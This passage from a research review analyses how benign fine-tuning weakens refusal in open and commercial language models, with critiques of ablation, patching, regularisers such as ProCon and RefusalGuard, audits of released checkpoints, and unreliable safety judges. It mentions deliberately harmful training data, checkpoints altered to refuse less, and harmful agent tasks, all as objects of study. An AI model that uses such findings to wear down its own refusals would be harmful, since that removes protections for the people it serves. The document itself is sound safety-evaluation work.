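Distillation thus preserved both Llama's behaviour and its dependence on the original kind of direction. Refusal replay preserved or improved the behaviour, but the model produced refusals in some other way. This change was already present after the first task, when ablation removed only 3% of refusals. The result suggests that, at least on Llama, replay teaches new refusals rather than preserving the old ones. The behavioural scores alone could not distinguish between these two possibilities.

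Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested one layer in each model and point out that a different direction or layer could account for the remaining refusals, so their results don't show that refusal became multi-dimensional.

The way researchers calculate the direction suggests another explanation. If training adds the same shift $c$ to the activations for harmful and harmless requests, the shift cancels:

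$$(\mu_{\text{harmful}}+c)-(\mu_{\text{harmless}}+c)=r.$$

A general push towards refusing could therefore be absent from $r$, and could survive ablation if it pointed in a different direction. It would also increase over-refusal. In both models in the table, the replay methods with higher over-refusal on XSTest did have smaller ablation effects. Researchers could test the idea directly by comparing requests that the model refuses with requests that it answers, instead of harmful requests with harmless ones.

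The Mistral results are harder to interpret. Ablation removed only 42% of refusals before any fine-tuning, so this direction never accounted for most of them. The −29% figure comes from very small counts. After task training, Mistral refused about 9 of the 60 requests, and ablation raised this to about 12. The effect had a standard deviation of 36 percentage points across three random seeds.

### Is refusal overridden or erased?

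Guo and colleagues argue that when ordinary fine-tuning stops a model from refusing, the old refusal mechanism is still inside the model, but a tendency to comply overrides it near the output. They compared the Llama model they had trained on 10,000 extra refusals with the same model after full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples.

Their first tool was the *logit lens*, which converts a layer's activations into next-token scores as if that layer were the last. For each harmful request, they found the highest score among a set of tokens associated with refusal and subtracted the highest score among tokens associated with compliance:

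$$m_\ell=\max_{t\in\text{refusal}}z_{\ell,t}-\max_{t\in\text{compliance}}z_{\ell,t}.$$

In the safer model, the *refusal margin* (the refusal score minus the compliance score) became positive near the output. After the Alpaca training, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and by more, so the margin never became positive.

The rising refusal score is weaker evidence than it seems. Adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single score has no fixed meaning. If the scores of all common opening words rise in late layers, the scores of refusal words will rise too, whether or not the model has detected harm. Running the same readout on harmless requests would be a useful control. If the refusal score rose just as much there, we could infer little from it about what the model had retained.

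### What a final-layer patch can establish

Guo and colleagues then used *activation patching*. While the fine-tuned model processed a harmful request, they replaced its activations at one layer, at the position where the answer begins, with those of the safer model. They measured how much of the difference in margin this restored:

$$\text{effect}_\ell=\frac{m_{\text{patched at }\ell}-m_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{m_{\text{safer}}-m_{\text{fine-tuned}}}.$$

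The effect grew with depth, and patching the final layer restored 96.9% of the margin. The reverse patch, from the fine-tuned model into the safer one, made the margin negative. The paper concludes that computation in the final layer is the main cause of the change.

The test almost guarantees this result, because the model calculates the margin from the final layer's activations at that position using only a normalisation step and the matrix that turns activations into scores. If both models had the same normalisation and matrix, patching the final layer would restore exactly 100% of the margin, even if all the damage had occurred in the first layer. The missing 3.1% presumably reflects small changes in those two parts.

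Patching earlier layers is more informative, but the results are still ambiguous. A patch in the middle of the network may restore little because later layers have changed, or because they still use unpatched activations from the words of the request. Swapping weights instead of activations would locate the damage better. If putting the safer model's last layer into the fine-tuned model restored most refusals, and swapping other layers did not, that would be good evidence that changes to the last layer caused the loss of refusals.

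The test also covers only the start of an answer, so a restored margin doesn't necessarily mean that the model will refuse. It can open with an apology and then comply.

### What fast recovery can establish

Guo and colleagues also started the model's answers with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. After fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples, this cut harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model trained on 10,000 extra refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one trained on 256. They reason that a fixed phrase adds no knowledge about safety, so the relevant representations must have survived.

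However, any language model is likely to continue an apology with a refusal, because such sentences usually continue that way. The phrase eliminated 96% of harmful answers in one model and 59% in the other. This general tendency alone should have produced similar reductions in both, so the larger safety dataset seems to have had a lasting effect. The model trained on it may have retained a representation of which requests are harmful, or just a stronger tendency to complete a stock refusal. Adding the same phrase to answers to harmless requests would help to distinguish these possibilities.

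Retraining also restored refusal quickly. Ten safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. We would expect this if refusal had survived in some form, but also if it were easy to teach.

The necessary control is a model that has never learned to refuse. If it needs hundreds of examples to reach the same level, the fine-tuned model must have retained something, but if it also needs only ten, fast recovery isn't evidence that anything survived. Guo and colleagues don't report this comparison. The nearest evidence comes from Pham and colleagues, whose apparently untrained Llama-2 still answered 14.4% of disguised harmful requests after seeing 250 safety examples. This suggests that previously trained models may have an advantage, but Pham and colleagues used harder requests and mixed the safety examples with 20,000 others.

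Recovery changed most capability scores by less than five points, and Guo and colleagues describe its side effects as minimal. But two of the eight recovered models lost 10.6 and 13.0 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. Both were trained on 10,000 extra refusals before full fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence that fine-tuning damages a model's decision to refuse more than its recognition of harm, in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and 7B on 10,000 solutions to maths, coding and general reasoning problems, each with a long passage of thinking before the answer. Harmful compliance rose from 10.0% to 20.3% on the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% on the 7B model.

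Zhu and colleagues then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take activations as input. After fine-tuning, one probe could still separate harmful from harmless requests with 98% accuracy. A second probe predicted whether the model would refuse, and its accuracy fell to that of always guessing the more common outcome. They conclude that the model can still recognise a harmful request, but that recognising it no longer leads to a refusal.

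The first result may have little to do with safety training. The harmless requests came from Alpaca and differ greatly from the harmful ones in subject and vocabulary, so a probe might separate the two just as well in a model that had never learned to refuse.

The second result could also be explained by the model deciding later whether to refuse. The fine-tuned model learned to think at length before answering. If the probe reads activations at the end of the request, as the paper's other measurements on requests do, it can't detect a decision the model makes while thinking. After fine-tuning, the smaller model still withheld harmful answers to about 80% of the requests and the larger one to about 75%, so both could still refuse.

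### ProCon: penalising movement along the direction

If movement along the refusal direction makes models refuse less, preventing that movement should preserve refusals. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this on three chat models in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*. They trained each with LoRA for ten passes over 6,659 reasoning examples and 10,000 Alpaca examples. The refusal direction rotated in all three models, most sharply during the first pass.

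Their method, ProCon, records where each token of a training answer lies along the original direction, then penalises any change:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_\ell\sum_j\big|\hat r_\ell^\top(h_{\ell,j}-h^0_{\ell,j})\big|\Big].$$

Here $h_{\ell,j}$ is the current activation for token $j$ at layer $\ell$, $h^0_{\ell,j}$ is the original model's activation, and $\hat r_\ell$ is the original refusal direction scaled to length 1. This resembles the version of learning without forgetting that Alssum and colleagues used, except that it restricts movement in only one direction per layer, leaving the other few thousand dimensions free for learning the task.

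Du and colleagues tried a mild penalty throughout training and a strong penalty only at the start, followed by ordinary training. They also tried adding 1,000 safety examples. The table shows average harmful compliance across six sets of requests, four of which use jailbreaks, and then accuracy on the reasoning task.

| Training | Llama-2-7B: harmful compliance / task (%) | Llama-3-8B: harmful compliance / task (%) | Qwen2-7B: harmful compliance / task (%) |
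|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1 / 41.6 | 5.7 / 73.6 | 18.9 / 63.4 |
| No penalty | 61.2 / 66.0 | 71.3 / 76.6 | 69.1 / 75.0 |
| Mild penalty throughout | 28.8 / 66.2 | 62.7 / 76.4 | 36.3 / 74.8 |
| Strong penalty at the start | 20.5 / 66.4 | 37.9 / 77.0 | 33.5 / 75.6 |
| Safety examples, no penalty | 35.3 / 66.8 | not reported | not reported |
| Mild penalty and safety examples | 17.0 / 66.8 | 12.5 / 76.8 | 21.2 / 75.8 |
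| Strong early penalty and safety examples | 12.9 / 67.0 | 9.2 / 76.2 | 17.6 / 76.0 |

Without safety examples, the penalty is a regulariser that contains no refusals, and it clearly helps. It roughly halved harmful compliance on Llama-2 and Qwen2 with almost no loss of task performance. But on Llama-3, the mild penalty reduced harmful compliance by only 8.6 points, and adding the safety examples reduced it by another 50. It is unclear how much the penalty contributed to the best Llama-3 and Qwen2 results, because Du and colleagues didn't report results for those models with safety examples alone.

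One explanation for the benefit of safety examples is geometric. Ordinary requests all lie towards one end of the refusal direction, so a penalty on them gives only a weak signal about changes at the other end. A penalty on harmless text can therefore affect refusal only indirectly, even when it uses a direction that researchers found with harmful requests.

The refusal direction itself may not be essential. SWAT, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, doesn't use one. Instead, it shifts more of the learning to parts of the network whose changes do less harm to safety. With the same safety examples, it reduced Llama-3's harmful compliance to 11.0%, compared with 9.2% for the best version of ProCon. A more direct test would apply an equally strong penalty along a random direction. If that worked as well, ProCon's benefit would come from restraining the model generally.

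Penalising only the last layer helped less than penalising every layer. On Llama-2, for example, harmful compliance was 48.3% with the last-layer penalty and 28.8% with the penalty on every layer. This is weak evidence against the idea that the damage is confined to the layers nearest the output, because the penalty on every layer was also stronger, as it summed many more terms.

The table doesn't show ProCon's main drawbacks. A strong penalty throughout training reduced the gain on the task, and applying one only at the start required about 4 extra passes over the data for the Llama models and 16 for Qwen2, or half as many with safety examples. The capability figures cover only the reasoning task, so they don't show whether the models kept their broader knowledge. The results also leave out over-refusal, which matters when a method adds safety examples.

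### The Safety-Direction Penalty

Zhu and colleagues extract their direction differently. They compare activations for a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful request, so differences between harmful and harmless topics cancel out. However, they use one fixed refusal text throughout, and the direction may partly reflect its wording. Their penalty is

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M}\big(\hat s_\ell^\top(h_\ell-h^0_\ell)\big)^2,$$

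where $\hat s_\ell$ is the safety direction at layer $\ell$ and $M$ is the set of layers that the penalty covers. The square makes the penalty grow quickly for large movements while almost ignoring small ones.

On the 7B model, penalising movement along the safety direction in five layers was enough to restore safety. On the 3B model, penalising seven layers reduced movement in those layers almost to zero, but safety didn't recover because the activations still moved along the safety direction in later layers. Extending the penalty to 14 layers restored safety. Later layers can reintroduce movement that was suppressed in earlier ones, so measuring a direction in only a few layers could make a model look safer than it is.

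| Measure (%) | Qwen2.5-3B: before / no penalty / penalty | Qwen2.5-7B: before / no penalty / penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 10.0 / 20.3 / 10.0 | 13.3 / 25.3 / 11.3 |
| Safety knowledge (SafetyBench) | 69.1 / 57.9 / 69.6 | 79.5 / 76.5 / 79.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29.7 / 28.6 / 25.9 | 33.3 / 35.7 / 31.3 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 4.2 / 5.8 / 3.8 | 10.4 / 10.8 / 15.0 |
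| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 0.4 / 4.2 / 2.5 | 10.4 / 7.5 / 9.6 |

The penalty returned harmful compliance to about its original level without any safety examples in the training data. The fine-tuning was meant to improve reasoning, but the penalised 3B model scored 25.9% on GPQA, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The 7B model did better on the 2024 competition maths problems but worse on GPQA. With only 448 GPQA questions and 30 problems in each maths test, most of these differences could be due to chance.

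Zhu and colleagues also found that the penalty worked on the 7B model partly by suppressing long thinking, where most of the harmful answers had occurred. Long thinking was much of what there was to learn from the data, so some of the protection may come from the model learning less.

The drop in the 3B model's SafetyBench score may not reflect lost knowledge about safety. The test allowed only 16 tokens for an answer and counted a missing answer as wrong, so a model that had learned to think first might run out of tokens before giving its choice.

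### Refusal survived in the larger model

Zhu and colleagues propose that reasoning and safety are coupled, so that improving reasoning would push the model away from refusal. In both models, the direction that separates correct from incorrect solutions points slightly away from the safety direction in the middle and later layers, with an average cosine of about −0.13 in the layers they first penalised.

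Their results on Qwen2.5-14B fit this account poorly. Two LoRA runs on the same kind of reasoning data raised its GPQA score from 38.4% to 46.7% and 44.2%, much larger gains than in either smaller model. Harmful compliance fell slightly, from 7.0% to 6.3% and 4.7%. This is a fairly clear case of refusal surviving benign fine-tuning that also improved performance, with LoRA as the only constraint on the model.

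Two other models also did not show the expected damage to refusal. Harmful compliance fell from 12.7% to 5.0% on Gemma 3 4B and from 34.0% to 30.7% on Ministral 3 3B. However, Ministral is a poor example of preserved general capability, because its GPQA score dropped from 41.5% to 19.0%.

Movement along the safety direction correlates modestly with harm, even in the models where refusal weakened. For each harmful request, Zhu and colleagues compared the average movement along this direction with the change in the harmfulness of the answer, and found rank correlations of 0.48 for the 3B model and 0.28 for the 7B model. The paper defines movement away from safety as negative, so the correlations should be negative if answers became more harmful as representations moved away from safety. The researchers presumably reversed one of the signs when calculating them.

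### RefusalGuard: protecting several directions

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, take up the idea that refusal depends on several directions. They leave the model's weights frozen and train small modules that edit its activations. If the columns of $B_\ell$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the refusal directions at layer $\ell$, the loss is

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{\ell\in S}\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|P_\ell|}\sum_{p\in P_\ell}\big\lVert B_\ell B_\ell^\top(\tilde h_{\ell,p}-h_{\ell,p})\big\rVert_2^2\Big].$$

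The sum covers the layers $S$ and token positions $P_\ell$ that the modules edit, and $\tilde h-h$ is the edit. The matrix $B_\ell B_\ell^\top$ extracts the part of the edit that lies in the span of the refusal directions, so an edit orthogonal to them adds nothing to the sum.

This formula compares activations immediately before and after each edit, whereas ProCon and the Safety-Direction Penalty compare the fine-tuned model with the original. An edit that avoids the refusal directions at one layer can still alter them in later layers, which process its effects. Zhu and colleagues' 3B experiment shows that movement in unpenalised layers can be enough to keep safety from recovering.

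The paper's main safety results come from a stress test on deliberately harmful data, so they are weak evidence about benign fine-tuning. In that test, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance stayed at or below 2% with RefusalGuard, compared with about 70% with ordinary LoRA. RefusalGuard reduced capability more than the other two penalties did. Llama scored 67.0% on grade-school maths with RefusalGuard and 76.0% with LoRA, and the gap was about 6.5 points on each of two other tests. Gemma-2-9B lost 6 to 10 points.

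The safety scores also seem inconsistent. On one set of requests, Llama with RefusalGuard refused 98% of the time, yet its answers averaged 2.4 for harmfulness, and about a third apparently received the highest score. If the harmfulness scale runs from 1 to 5, as these figures suggest, a model that almost always refuses should average close to 1. One of the two measures must be inaccurate for many of the answers.

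## Released fine-tuned models and the reliability of their safety scores

Nearly all the models discussed so far come from experiments, and researchers often tuned them on one narrow dataset. Developers who release a model usually mix many datasets, adjust the settings by trial and error, and stop when the model works for its intended use. Released models show what happens to refusal in ordinary practice, but the causes are much harder to identify than in an experiment.

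### Jupiter-N, a released model trained with replay

*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes the training of Locai Labs' 120-billion-parameter model. The training starts from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, whose weights and training data are public, and adds Welsh, knowledge of British customs and skill at using a computer terminal.

| Training data | Examples | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
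| Terminal sessions | 30,000 | 595.9 |
| Welsh and English parallel texts | 37,500 | 9.8 |
| Machine-translated Welsh chat | 20,000 | 35.9 |
| British culture and the model's own identity | 3,400 | 1.6 |
| Replay: Nemotron's original instruction-following data | 15,000 | 52.0 |
| Replay: Nemotron's new answers to chat prompts | 8,200 | 13.3 |
| Replay: Nemotron's reasoning traces | 2,100 | 3.3 |

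Replay makes up 22% of the examples but about 10% of the tokens. Drayson trained a rank-16 LoRA for one pass over this mix, so Jupiter-N combines LoRA with general replay. The replayed data may contain some refusals, but Drayson does not describe a step that selects them.

| Test (%) | Nemotron | Jupiter-N |
|---|---|---|
| School science in Welsh | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| General knowledge in Welsh | 56.0 | 61.3 |
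| Terminal tasks | 43.6 | 52.7 |
| Instruction following (IFEval), reasoning off / on | 79.9 / 90.2 | 81.0 / 90.2 |
| Grade-school maths | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| Harmful agent tasks completed, reasoning off / on | 78.6 / 55.4 | 73.4 / 53.8 |

Jupiter-N learned its new skills and kept its maths and instruction-following scores. It also completed slightly fewer tasks in AgentHarm, a set of 110 malicious jobs for AI agents, such as fraud and cyberattacks. This change is too small to establish that the model became safer, although Drayson reports it as an improvement in safety. If we treat each task as either completed or not, the difference between two runs has a standard error of 6 or 7 percentage points.

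The AgentHarm figure also measures completion rather than refusal, and the technical report gives no refusal or over-refusal rate before or after tuning. An agent that accepts a malicious task and fails at it would look safer than one that succeeds. Such failures probably don't explain the drop here, since Jupiter-N got better at terminal work. The bigger problem is that Nemotron already completed 78.6% of the harmful tasks with reasoning off, so it had little refusal to lose. Drayson also didn't test harmful requests in Welsh, which the model had just learned.

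We also can't tell how much the replay helped, because there is no 120-billion-parameter version without it. In trials on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron, the instruction-following score was 86.1% without replay and 88.2% with it, close to the original model's 88.7%. The maths score was 81.7% without replay and 81.1% with it, down from 85.8% in the original. Other settings also changed between these trials, and none of the trials tested safety.

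Replaying a model's own answers during fine-tuning may weaken refusal only a little. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained Llama-3.2-1B on questions from Dolly and Alpaca, paired with either the datasets' answers or the model's own. Training on its own answers led to much less harmful compliance, which suggests that unfamiliar answers cause most of the loss of refusal. However, more than three quarters of Jupiter-N's examples came from other sources.

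### Audits of shared models

Audits test models that other people have released. In an early audit, *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) tested two popular community versions of each of six small chat models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. They measured how often a classifier flagged the output as hateful. The results were hard to predict from a model's stated purpose, and versions of Llama-3.1-8B tuned for Chinese and German showed no credible change.

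Toxicity is a poor measure of refusal, because a model can give polite instructions for a crime. One community version of Gemma-2-2B was meant to refuse less, yet only 0.8% of its outputs were toxic, compared with 0.6% for the original.

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested compliance more directly by giving 72 models control of a simulated hospital robot and 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. They paired the 14 medical fine-tunes among these models with general-purpose counterparts. The medical version violated medical ethics less often in seven pairs, and its violation rate was 3.4 points lower on average, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.451).

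Medical fine-tuning may still affect safety. The UltraMedical models did better than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe did worse. MedGemma did worse at 4 billion parameters and better at 27 billion. All 17 Llama models in the study had violation rates above 60%, so many of the pairs probably had little refusal to lose in this setting.

In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, a larger study of 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) also found that fine-tuned models often improved on some safety tests and got worse on others.

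Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, also measured over-refusal and general capability, so their audit is the most useful for judging whether refusal and general capability can change independently. They compared 12 public checkpoints with the Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B chat models. The table shows the changes for a selection of these checkpoints, in percentage points. Negative numbers are worse in every column.

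| Checkpoint | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmless requests accepted | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: APIGen-FC | −1.1 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Llama: code-instruct | −3.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| Llama: Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| Qwen: Sushi-Coder | −13.5 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| Qwen: DynaGuard | +0.5 | −23.0 | −13.6 |
| Qwen: Qwen3-1.7B-FC | +18.5 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

General capability fell in all 12 checkpoints, and in nine of them it fell by more than safety did. This differs from the LoRA experiments of Guo and colleagues, where MMLU held steady while refusal failed. One of the three exceptions is the pretrained Llama, which the researchers count as a fine-tune although the chat model was built from it. Without it, the average loss of safety in the Llama group drops from 4.9 points to 3.1. Another exception is a version deliberately altered to refuse less.

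The third exception, Aegis-SFT-DPO, lost 14.2 points on safety and 12.5 on general capability. Its scores resemble those of the pretrained Llama on all the measures, so its makers may have started from that model, in which case Aegis-SFT-DPO never had the chat model's refusals to lose.

Han and Takahashi also measured how far the refusal direction had rotated. The cosine between the original and fine-tuned directions ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 among the small Llama models, and across 20 checkpoints it was only weakly related to losses in overall score. This agrees with the factorial study's finding that the angle can't rank models by safety, but the test is weak because the overall score also includes knowledge and over-refusal, which may be unrelated to the rotation.

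### Why audits cannot isolate a regulariser

Measuring the effect of replay or a KL penalty requires two models with the same starting point, task data and training settings, one trained with the regulariser and one without. Public repositories almost never contain such a pair. Hawkins and colleagues didn't have full details of the methods or data behind the community models, and many model cards omit the same information.

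More models wouldn't solve this, because developers' choices tend to go together. Someone careful enough to replay old data may also use a low learning rate, inspect the answers and discard bad checkpoints. If replayed models refused more reliably, replay might not be the reason. The audits also can't show how common lost refusal is among public models, because Hawkins and colleagues chose models by downloads, while Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented ones and deliberately included some unsafe ones.

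### Models behind a commercial service

Fine-tuning through a company's service adds another unknown, because the customer never sees the weights. In 2025, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Dolly and Alpaca through OpenAI's service. They note that OpenAI moderated fine-tuning data for explicitly harmful examples. This moderation can't prevent the loss of refusal caused by benign data, which contains no such examples.

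Harmful compliance in OpenAI's model followed a very different pattern from that in the open models in the same study. The researchers suspect that OpenAI applied further safety measures, either during fine-tuning or when the model answered. Partway through the study, OpenAI warned them that their account had generated political campaign material. Ten questions in the safety test almost certainly triggered the warning.

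A filter that blocks harmful answers may work as well as a refusal for a customer's users, but it prevents outsiders from telling whether the tuned model still refuses by itself. Qi and colleagues found a large rise in harmful answers when they tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. The contrast with GPT-4o-mini could be due to a more robust model, a better filter or different training.

### Safe answers, refusals and nonsense

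Judges can disagree even when researchers have full access to a model. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen chat models with LoRA on five benign datasets. They then asked the models 1,840 harmful questions from four benchmarks. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, judged whether each answer was harmful. For the models tuned on Alpaca, the researchers also used the judge from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, which decides whether an answer complies with the request.

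Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, because a model can respond to a bad request without saying anything dangerous. It might explain the risks, or try to help and produce something useless. Fraser and colleagues give an example of the second case, in which a tuned Llama was asked for insults to use on a relative at dinner and replied with a gloomy remark about the economy. The SORRY-Bench judge counted this as compliance, although a toxicity classifier scored it only 0.04 out of 1. The same classifier gave a much higher toxicity score, 0.55, to an answer that refused to insult Asian students and scolded the user for xenophobia.

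Another problem is that incoherent answers can be scored as harmful. ARC, one of the five datasets, consists of multiple-choice science questions with one-letter answers, and models tuned on it sometimes answered harmful questions with a single letter too. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe. Qwen3-4B's measured harmfulness rose from 27.0% to 48.7% after ARC training, but meaningless single-letter replies may account for much of the rise.

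The SORRY-Bench judge should make the opposite mistake if it follows its instructions, which count an answer as compliance only if it helps with the request. A single-letter answer doesn't help, so a model that can no longer write a sentence would look safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend checking coherence alongside safety, and they used perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts a text. They also suggest rewriting harmful questions in the format of the new task, since a model tuned to pick letters may pick a harmful option when offered one.

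### Two judges, three checkpoints

In a hypothetical example, three checkpoints of one model each respond to 100 harmful requests, and a careful human reader sorts the responses.

| Checkpoint | Refusals | Harmless attempts to comply | Harmful answers | Single letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| B | 55 | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| C | 40 | 0 | 10 | 50 |

A compliance judge counts both kinds of attempt to comply, but not the letters. A harmfulness judge counts the harmful answers and mistakenly counts 30 of the 50 letters as harmful.

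| Checkpoint | Compliance judge (%) | Harmfulness judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 + 25 = 30 | 25 |
| B | 30 + 15 = 45 | 15 |
| C | 0 + 10 = 10 | 10 + 30 = 40 |

The compliance judge ranks the checkpoints C, A, B from safest to least safe, and the harmfulness judge ranks them B, A, C. Correcting the mistake about letters would give C, B, A, but C has the lowest true rate of harmful compliance only because half its answers are useless. If the question is whether refusal survived, A is the best of the three because it kept the most refusals.

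Harmfulness and compliance scores can diverge similarly on real checkpoints. For Llama-3.2-1B, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness could fall between the first and fifth passes over the data while compliance rose. This may help explain why their results appear to conflict with an earlier study. Fraser and colleagues used the compliance judge and found that harm rose or stayed high with further training, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues relied mainly on Llama Guard and found that safety usually got worse in the first two passes and then improved. The studies also used different learning rates and tasks.

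### Different questions and repeated runs

The choice of test questions can also reverse a result. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B was less harmful than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on 500 clearly malicious questions from BeaverTails.

Random variation makes small differences in safety scores hard to trust. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run five times, changing only the random seed, which affects things such as the order of the examples. After four passes over Dolly, harmful compliance in Llama-3.2-1B ranged from 73% to 82%, a difference of about 40 answers to 440 questions. Sampling answers at a higher temperature, which makes the output more random, raised the Llama models' average harmful compliance but had no clear effect on Mistral. One tuned Llama refused a request on one attempt and complied with it on another.

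The size of the damage in that study is harder to interpret because the paper describes its Llama and Mistral models as instruction-tuned but links to the pretrained versions. If the researchers used the pretrained versions, fine-tuning may mostly have taught the models to answer questions at all. Either way, the variation between seeds is a reason for caution, because many comparisons between regularisers rest on a single run.

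### Comparing safety at equal capability

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should choose the training settings that perform best on the new task, as a practitioner would, and then measure safety. They demonstrated this approach with SafeLoRA, the projection method that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado had tested without measuring task performance. They chose the most accurate checkpoint for ordinary LoRA and reported both the most accurate and the least harmful checkpoints for SafeLoRA.

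| Model | Llama-3.1-8B, maths: accuracy / harmfulness (%) | Qwen3-4B, ARC: accuracy / harmfulness (%) | Qwen3-8B, science: accuracy / harmfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.9 / 5.1 | 78.2 / 27.0 | 23.7 / 6.8 |
| LoRA | 68.5 / 6.9 | 86.9 / 48.7 | 77.7 / 5.7 |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.8 / 3.2 | 85.9 / 5.8 | 75.9 / 9.7 |
| SafeLoRA, least harmful | 49.7 / 2.5 | 84.8 / 4.5 | 67.8 / 6.6 |

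On maths, the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint lost less than one point of accuracy and more than halved harmfulness. The least harmful checkpoint lowered harmfulness by only another 0.7 points, or about 13 answers, and lost nearly all the new skill, yet it would rank first if only safety were reported. On science questions, both SafeLoRA checkpoints of Qwen3-8B were less accurate and more harmful than the ordinary LoRA checkpoint. Harmfulness was 9.7% in the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint, compared with 5.7% for ordinary LoRA, and the least harmful SafeLoRA checkpoint lost about 10 points of accuracy.

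The large improvement on ARC probably overstates the safety benefit, because the model trained with ordinary LoRA produced single letters that Llama Guard misjudged. The "least harmful" figures also somewhat overstate safety, because the researchers used the same questions to choose the checkpoints and to report their safety. Choosing checkpoints on one set of harmful questions and reporting results on another would remove that bias.
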